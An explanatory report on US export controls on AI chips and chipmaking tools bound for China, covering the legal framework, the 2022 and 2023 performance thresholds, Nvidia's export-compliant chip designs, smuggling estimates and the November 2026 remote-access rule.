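# How Broad Should Semiconductor Export Controls Be? Breadth, Split Standards and Continuing Adjustment

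## What do chip export controls restrict, and what choices shape them?

An export control forbids sending goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments have long applied these controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2019 the United States has applied them to semiconductors bound for China, especially AI chips (processors for training or running AI models, usually in data centres), and to the machines that make them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists two stated aims: to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, and to curtail the computing and AI work that depends on them.

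Export controls leave much of the chip trade legal. In September 2025, Chinese firms could still buy older-generation manufacturing technology, materials and, under licence, some advanced chips. Officials, companies and analysts disagree about how much the controls should cover and whether that coverage should stay fixed as the technology changes. Buyers get around controls that are too narrow, but if the controls are too broad, the exporting country loses sales, allies and influence over technical standards, the agreed specifications that let different makers' products work together.

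### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip begins as a design file. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. The file then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the best known.

The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. Deposition machines lay down thin films, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto them with light, and etching machines cut the pattern out. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. The Dutch government blocks their export to China, which should in principle put the two- and three-nanometre generations of chips out of China's reach, according to *Balancing the Ledger*,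 from the Washington think tank CSIS. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a plant joins the processor and memory into one unit.

No country holds all of these steps. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that the United States led in chip design and South Korea had two-thirds of the memory market. A handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had nearly two-thirds of the market for chipmaking tools, and Asia had 80 percent of the world's foundries and assembly plants. Those shares have changed since then, but the geography has changed less. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a 2026 essay critical of the controls, Paul Triolo writes that logic chips (processors) are made in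 Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan, and memory chips in South Korea, Japan and the Korean-owned plants in China.

This spread limits what Washington can do alone, since a Chinese buyer refused by an American toolmaker may find a Japanese or Dutch one. It also gives Washington leverage over foreign factories that depend on American machines and software. Some links in the chain are easier to police than others. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chipmaking tools are heavy, come in small lots and need skilled installation and maintenance, whereas factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them easily.

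### How a control works in law

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its predecessor lapsed repeatedly, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the system running for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. The 2018 Act has no expiry date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Its statement of policy allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy and "only to the extent necessary" for security or foreign policy (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4811*). A later clause calls for controls to focus on "core technologies" capable of posing a serious threat (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). Another requires the government to evaluate the controls' impact on American technological leadership "on an ongoing basis" (official text, govinfo). The Act therefore addresses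 the disputes over breadth and adjustment but does not settle either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules. Each entry on its control list has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Nearly all goods of American origin fall under the regulations, so even an unlisted item can need a licence if it is going to a restricted customer.

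BIS must decide a license application, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments within nine days. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it, and a reviewing department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Departments that disagree can appeal through three levels of committee and then to the President.

A licence requirement is therefore not yet a ban, and its effect depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, whereas under case-by-case review it weighs each application without one. The difference can be very large in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS reportedly approved licences worth over $100 billion for sales to the telecommunications company Huawei and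 the chipmaker SMIC, both of which were already under restriction. A licence permits a sale but does not prove that one took place. BIS can also waive individual licences for a trusted buyer through its validated end-user programme, which for years covered Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China.

Huawei and SMIC are on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send most American items without a licence. End-use controls instead apply when an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the goods will serve a restricted purpose. American end-use controls spread in the 1990s as "catch-all" rules against chemical, biological and missile programmes. Later rules on military end uses and end users covered a wider set of Chinese buyers, including SMIC, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China Current Policies and Trends*, a paper from CSET, a research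 centre at Georgetown University.

Two further rules extend American controls to products made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is covered if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, typically 25 percent. At that level, a foreign server worth $100,000 would be covered if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20,000. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 BIS used it to require a licence for chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei on American equipment.

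BIS can impose these controls quickly. It issued its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has finished commenting. BIS said it did this partly because advance notice would let buyers stockpile, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Four dimensions of breadth

The controls' breadth has at least four parts, which BIS can change separately, though people often argue about it as if it were one quantity.

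The most visible dimension of breadth is the range of items controlled. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to the goods that need a licence for China, extending its controls on AI hardware beyond the processor. A second dimension is the set of destinations and firms covered. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries in which they own at least half. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

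Uses are harder to write into a rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It exempts the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media, even though these may run on the same chips as restricted work. The last choice is how far controls reach into other countries. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted countries whose policies aligned with American ones.

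A control can be broad in one dimension and narrow in another. The 2019 listing of Huawei covered almost every American item but applied to only one corporate group, and for a year it left foreign-made chips largely unrestricted. The October 2022 rules covered only a limited class of advanced chips and tools but applied to a whole country.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A control is too broad when it blocks trade worth more than the security gained, and too narrow when buyers can still get an easy substitute for what it blocks.

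Export controls can block harmless sales or allow dangerous ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other, mainly because officials cannot see how a chip will be used. The same chip can rank videos or simulate a weapon, and often the exporter doesn't know the use either. A workable rule has to rest on facts that a compliance lawyer can check, such as a chip's speed or a buyer's address and owner, which are rough proxies for military use. If BIS lowers the permitted speed, it stops more dangerous purchases but also more harmless ones. If it raises the speed, harmless trade recovers, but the best chip still on sale becomes a better substitute for the banned ones. Lists of firms have the same weakness, because a short list can be evaded through an unlisted intermediary and a long one catches companies with no military business.

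Better information and better cooperation between governments can ease the tension. The clearest evidence is that a control can involve both errors at once. American regulations define foreign availability as a non-American supply of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Fergusson and colleagues observe that where such a supply exists, the control misses its purpose and also handicaps American firms. This has happened with chipmaking tools. CNAS recounts that in 2002 Congress's auditors judged American restrictions on tool sales to China ineffective, in large part because European and Japanese companies kept selling equipment less than two generations behind the best. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, a more recent House committee report made much the same complaint about foreign toolmakers that sell to Chinese firms under looser rules than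 their American competitors face.

In such a case the control covers enough items but not enough countries. Persuading allies to match it may reduce both errors, though allies could lose sales and their agreement may require diplomatic concessions. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when the United States decides in its own rules which chips to block and for which buyers.

### What the controls are for

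Whether a control is too broad depends on what it is supposed to achieve. Official statements mix three aims that call for different designs.

The oldest aim is to deny military use. The 2018 Act refers to items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. Taken alone, this aim favours controls on particular users and purposes, which let ordinary commerce continue. The usual objection is that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to turn commercial technology to military ends, makes military and civilian customers hard to separate. Triolo thinks this objection is overstated. He calls the policy vague and says that armed forces everywhere draw on civilian technology. But his second point also supports the objection, because it makes it hard to be confident that a chip sold to a civilian buyer will stay in civilian use.

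Delaying a rival is a different aim, and it needs a wider control. According to CSIS, the Biden administration aimed in October 2022 to cut off China's access to high-end chips, stop it from making its own, and stop it from developing the tools to make them. A control meant to delay China can succeed even if China eventually builds a substitute, say five years later than it otherwise would have, provided that the delay was worth the cost.

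Keeping a lead is even more demanding, because it depends on American progress as well as China's. A control that slows China but also reduces the revenue American firms spend on research could leave the gap no wider. Whether export controls should pursue this aim at all is also disputed. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for the view that they were never designed to maintain American technological dominance.

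In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set aside the earlier "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies.

The older sliding-scale approach builds regular loosening into the policy, while the newer approach gives officials a reason never to loosen the limit. Suppose the best chip doubles in power every two years, and China may buy chips two generations old and has no other source. On a sliding scale, the limit rises as the best chips improve, so the gap between those chips and the ones China can buy stays fourfold. If the limit is frozen at today's level, the gap grows to thirty-two-fold after six years.

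Sullivan paired this with a promise of restraint, a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence", which became the standard description of the policy. The two are hard to reconcile. Triolo objects that officials also named advanced computing, biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns, which made the yard very large from the start. The yard also grows over time, because a fixed limit covers more of the market each year as the industry advances and once exceptional products become ordinary.

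The limits have changed over time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a clear long-term expansion since October 2022 that came "in fits and starts". The sequence below includes the loosening of mid-2025, which covered the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit under the limits then in force.

| Date | Measure |
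|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List. |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei. |
| December 2020 | BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List and publishes a list of military end users. |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China as a whole. |
| January 2023 | BIS extends the October 2022 controls to Macau. |
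| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits and adds licence requirements for some activities of Chinese-owned firms worldwide. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more tools and 140 organisations, and widens the foreign direct product rule. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20 and similar chips. |
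| May 2025 | BIS announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for chip-design software. |
| July 2025 | BIS drops the software requirement after China agrees to resume licensing rare earth magnets. |
| August 2025 | BIS approves the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China, with 15 percent of proceeds to go to the US government. |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule and ends validated end-user status for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, effective 31 December. |
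| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year. |
| Early 2026 | Washington sets conditions for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China; by late February it has approved none. |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale remote access to AI chips by Chinese companies and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

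## How is the line between a controlled and an uncontrolled chip drawn?

BIS decides whether an AI chip needs a licence mainly from numbers on the manufacturer's data sheet. It does not define AI for this purpose. When exporters asked for a definition, Kendler (2022) replied in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters. BIS set those parameters in October 2022 and rewrote them a year later. Both versions start from a measure of computing power, now called total processing performance (TPP).

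### Counting a chip's computing power

AI work consists largely of one step repeated many times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The industry counts that step as two operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore defines the measure as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. Data sheets usually include the factor of two already, so an exporter can simply multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992.

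The bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits will typically manage 600 trillion at 8 bits, and both figures give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The exporter adds up the speeds of all the processing units on the chip, using the highest speed the manufacturer claims but leaving out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

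The 2022 version multiplied bits by operations without clearly defining an operation, and companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed and rewrote the measure with its technical advisory committee.

A foundry may not know the TPP of the chips it makes, so in 2023 BIS added a cruder warning sign for foundries. If a chip for a restricted destination or a Chinese-owned customer has more than 50 billion transistors and comes with high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should presume it needs a licence unless it can show otherwise.

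### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new entry on the control list, 3A090, for advanced chips, and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications to China. A chip fell under the entry only if it met two conditions together:

- computing power of 4,800 or more, which Kendler described as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits
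- a chip-to-chip link of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The link figure adds up traffic in both directions. It excludes traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the new entries by the law firm Arent Fox.

The link mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a chip with a slow link spends part of its time waiting. Requiring both conditions left out fast chips poorly suited to large clusters, which fitted Kendler's statement that BIS had scoped the measures narrowly. The limits were also very close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, which exceeded the computing limit by 4 percent and had a link of exactly 600 GB/s.

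But when a test has two conditions, a designer can choose which one to miss. Nvidia chose the link, selling China first the A800, an A100 with the link cut to 400 GB/s, and then the H800, which did the same for the newer H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips inside as basically identical to the restricted ones. The H800 also lost some 64-bit performance, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI.

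The A800 was as fast as the A100 at AI arithmetic, and the H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. In effect, the 2022 rule did not cap a chip's speed as long as its link stayed below 600 GB/s.

### The October 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route by dropping the link condition. It said it had learned that chips outside the first rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In reply to one commenter, BIS says that it retains the link parameter, but the new version of 3A090 contains none. The National Law Review, a legal news outlet, also interprets the change as a removal. A lower link figure, 150 GB/s, remains in a separate, less restrictive entry.

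Later experience supports the judgment that a slower link was a weak barrier. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work among them to compensate for the slow links.

The new test uses computing power alone or computing power combined with performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

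A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. It excludes memory stacks. The rule sorts chips into two tiers.

| Tier | Computing power alone, or with low density | Lower computing power with higher density |
|---|---|---|
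| Strict (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS reviews licence applications to export strict-tier data-centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. Sellers can export lower-tier data-centre chips there after notifying BIS, if BIS raises no objection.

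The table below applies both tests to five Nvidia chips, using the peak 16-bit speeds of their standard server versions.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Density | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled, strict tier |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | Not controlled: misses the link condition | Controlled, strict tier |
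| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled, strict tier |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | Not controlled: misses the link condition | Controlled, strict tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | Not controlled: misses the computing condition | Not controlled |

The A800 and H800 fail the new test at once, because their TPP is above 4,800 and nothing else matters. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the change, takes longer to check:

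1. Its TPP of 2,368 is below 4,800, so it avoids the first strict condition.
2. It has more than 1,600 TPP, but its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. That is below 5.92, so it avoids the second strict condition.
3. The lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of its density. The H20 misses this by 32, a little over 1 percent.
4. The remaining condition needs a density of 3.2, and the H20 falls short of that too.

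Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the link between chips and leaving processing performance unchanged. It reversed this approach with the H20, which kept the full link speed because the controls no longer counted it, but had 85 percent less processing performance than the H100.

The H20 also came close to the highest performance the rule allowed. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 would need a density under 1.6 to stay out of the lower tier, and therefore more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 860 square millimetres, so a single-die data-centre chip had a practical TPP ceiling just under 2,400. The H20 reached almost 99 percent of it. It stayed outside 3A090 until the government imposed a separate licence requirement in April 2025.

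### What density prevents, and what it catches by accident

BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling a restricted chip's computing power out of many smaller chips. If a manufacturer divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, so a test of computing power alone would not restrict them. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and they would stay in the strict tier. The manufacturer would have to divide the H100 into ten chips to bring each one's TPP below 1,600 and out of that tier. The buyer would then have to wire ten small chips together and would lose more time to communication between them.

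The density limit also makes compliance more expensive, because a seller can lower a chip's density only by using more silicon for the same computing power. Disabling part of a chip lowers its density because the calculation counts the area of the whole die, including the parts that are switched off. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that manufacturers routinely sell chips with some units disabled, often to salvage dies with small defects.

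The same formula catches some weak chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,700 on a die of 200 square millimetres has a density of 8.5, which puts it in the strict tier, although it has less computing power than the uncontrolled H20. A small, efficient chip for running modest models could have these specifications. Newer manufacturing processes make the problem worse because they fit more computing power into each square millimetre.

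BIS foresaw part of this and exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The exemption covers most gaming hardware. It also makes whether a chip is controlled depend partly on how the company advertises it, and BIS asked the public to help define a non-data-centre chip more precisely.

The density and TPP limits apply to individual chips, so they don't restrict how many a buyer can get. About seven H20s match one H100 in peak arithmetic. A separate control covers whole machines by restricting supplies for supercomputers in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. One commenter warned that a buyer could start below this threshold and quietly add equipment later, and BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data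 centres would increasingly fall within the definition.

### Why one number misleads

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance, but the chip also has to fetch data from memory. Either arithmetic or memory access can limit its speed, depending on the task.

In training, a chip processes many examples together and uses each of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) many times per read, so arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. When the model generates text for a user, it produces one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. The chip must read the weights again for each token but does little arithmetic with each weight.

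The H100 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, but the H20 has faster memory, which delivers about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the standard H100. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. When serving one user, the H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read these weights for each token, and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them. On this simplified count, the H20 generates about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48.

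The H20's advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The H20 is therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training and heavily loaded services but a good one for fast replies to a few users at a time, a difference that a single limit on arithmetic does not capture.

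The rules on memory did not close the gap. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, later rules restrict high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package, but they exempt memory already packaged with a processor, so they did not cover the H20's own memory. BIS could add memory bandwidth to the test for processors, though each extra condition needs its own threshold. If a chip is controlled only when it meets every condition, as in 2022, a designer can avoid the controls by missing any one. Controlling chips that meet any one condition makes the rule harder to avoid but covers more harmless products.

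### A sharp limit or a zone of review

With a sharp limit, companies know in advance what they may sell, but they can also design chips to fall just below it. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 is not meaningfully safer than one with 4,800, yet the 2022 rule treated them differently.

The lower tier of 2023 was an attempt to make that cutoff less abrupt. It works through a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which also covers gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more but excludes military buyers. For a sale to China, the seller needs a written purchase order (samples excepted) and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other departments then have 25 calendar days to examine the sale, after which the seller finds out whether it may use the exception. Officials thus learn who wants chips near the limit and can stop a worrying sale without banning the product for everyone.

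The review zone creates uncertainty, since a company may design a chip for it and then find that officials object to its customers. The zone also lowers the threshold that companies design around from 4,800 to 2,400 but does not remove it. The H20 is just below the level at which notification begins, which suggests that Nvidia preferred a slower chip it could sell freely to a faster one that needed clearance for each order.

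In 2023, BIS also asked for designs that would let a group of up to, for example, 256 AI chips work together at full speed but communicate with anything outside the group at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Chips limited in this way could be exempt from the control. This would bring back the link test at a far lower threshold, since the A800's link was 400 times faster. It would target large-scale training more directly than TPP does, but only if buyers could not get around the limit, and BIS specifically asked for designs that would make this hard.

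### How far apart the chips are

How much a limit holds back a buyer depends on how fast the unrestricted chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT measured the rate of improvement across 102 data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, released from 2007 to 2025. They took specifications mainly from Nvidia's documents, filled gaps from public databases, and fitted a steady growth rate to each characteristic.

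| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | about 15 years |

The rates depend on which chips and circuits one counts. The research group Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed grew by only 36 percent a year. It covered a wider range of devices from several makers and treated the specialised AI circuits separately, whereas the MIT group counted the fastest circuits on each Nvidia chip. The MIT figure is probably the better guide to what a buyer of Nvidia's AI chips could get. Both figures are based on theoretical peak speeds, which chips may not reach in real work.

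The study then compares the best chip available in the United States with the best one that Nvidia could export under each set of rules. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 has a TPP of 56,000. Under the limits of October 2023, which BIS carried over into its January 2025 rule, the best exportable chip was the H20, whose TPP is 23.6 times lower. Under the October 2022 rule, which allowed exports of the H800, the gap would have been only 3.54 times. The decision to allow some exports of the H200 would narrow the gap to the same 3.54 times, because the H200 and H800 have the same peak arithmetic speed.

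The 3.54 ratio probably overstates the effect of the 2022 rule. If that rule had stayed in force, Nvidia could have slowed the link between its newer chips, as it did with the H800, and the gap in TPP might have disappeared. The 23.6 ratio depends on the B300's unusually high speed with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, about 15 times the H20's. The B300 has only about twice the H20's memory bandwidth. The study assumes that the controls work and that no supplier outside their reach sells a comparable chip.

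By the study's estimates, which rest on incomplete price data, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on the H20, and 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on the H200. A well-funded buyer can therefore make up part of the difference by buying more of the weaker chips, but would need more electricity and more links between chips.

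## What happens when a control is too narrow?

Buyers have found gaps in the American chip controls several times since 2022. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules of 2022 to 2024, sorts these gaps into technical blind spots, lawful products that fall just under a limit, and illegal evasion.

Some controls are too narrow because officials misjudge what a buyer needs or can do. CSIS argues that the officials who wrote the October 2022 rules underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips. Those rules also left high-bandwidth memory on sale for two more years. The most public surprise came in September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. SMIC made the processor on older lithography machines by splitting each fine pattern into several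 coarser exposures, as TSMC had done for its early 7-nanometre chips.

Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 are the main examples of chips that were lawful to export because they fell under a limit. In late 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit and it could still do AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS had taken about eleven months to restrict the A800, and it took longer to restrict the H20.

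CSIS cites press investigations into smuggling that found bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. BIS extended its licence requirements to 43 more countries in 2023, and in December 2024 it gave exporters eight new warning signs to check. Smuggling alone does not show that a rule is too narrow, since smugglers also break broad rules. But officials can seldom follow a chip after its first sale, so they tend to respond by requiring licences in more places.

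### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

Foundries may also not know how their chips will be used, because they work from a customer's design file and may never see the finished product. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. BIS had required a licence to make such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Government officials told Gregory Allen of CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all.

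The rules then in force did little to help a foundry spot such an order. The warning sign that BIS added in 2023 depended partly on whether a chip had high-bandwidth memory, but a die can leave the foundry before another plant adds the memory. The foundry relied largely on the customer's word about the chip's performance and purpose. If the customer hides the real buyer, the order also involves evasion, so CSIS's categories overlap.

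BIS responded with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made at about 16 nanometres or below is a strict-tier AI chip for data centres. In its original form the rule gave the foundry three main ways to overcome the presumption:

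- The chip's designer is a company that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests to the same thing.

An unknown designer's description of its own chip is no longer enough. The foundry needs evidence from a company that BIS trusts or from one that handles the finished product and can estimate its transistor count.

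### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling differ widely because they rest on indirect evidence. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because they relied heavily on press investigations and other public evidence.

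*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure, though for a different period. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is about 1.1 million chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which is roughly right for an H100. At 2 kilowatts each, a plausible figure for newer models, it is 750,000.

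SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving the supply chain with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the first number is consistently larger. It also uses customs data, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of this difference arises because Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

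The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues look at the average value per unit. For the Indonesian and Malaysian trade, it is $350,000 to $450,000, which they think only AI servers can explain. The average rose steeply in 2026, so the CNAS estimate for 2024 and the later SemiAnalysis total could both be right.

From public trade statistics alone, Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, or 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years, the firm's private sources and routes that these customs figures miss. They believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. The customs data are good evidence that diversion is large, but they support only part of the total.

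BIS also pursues individual companies. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six affiliates on the Entity List over concerns that they had diverted AI chips to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). By then Megaspeed had reportedly agreed deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Listing a company can stop its future orders but does not recover chips that have already moved.

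### Renting instead of importing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent controlled chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A developer in Beijing could send its data and program to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it without the chips ever entering China.

The gap predated the chip controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It understood an export to mean sending hardware, software or controlled technology abroad, and a customer who only used someone else's machine received none of these.

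Whether a licence was needed depended on who owned the chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to its data centre in a third country. After BIS moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule and then declined to enforce that rule, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

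The rental business grew large. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system Washington had chosen for good reasons.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS reviews applications case by case. The same requirement applies when the computing power is for companies from Macau or the other countries under an American arms embargo. A company's nationality depends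 on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data centre can thus provide Chinese companies with up to 758 H100s without a licence, or up to 214 of Nvidia's B300s, which each have a TPP of 56,000. Unlike the limits on individual chips, this limit restricts quantity.

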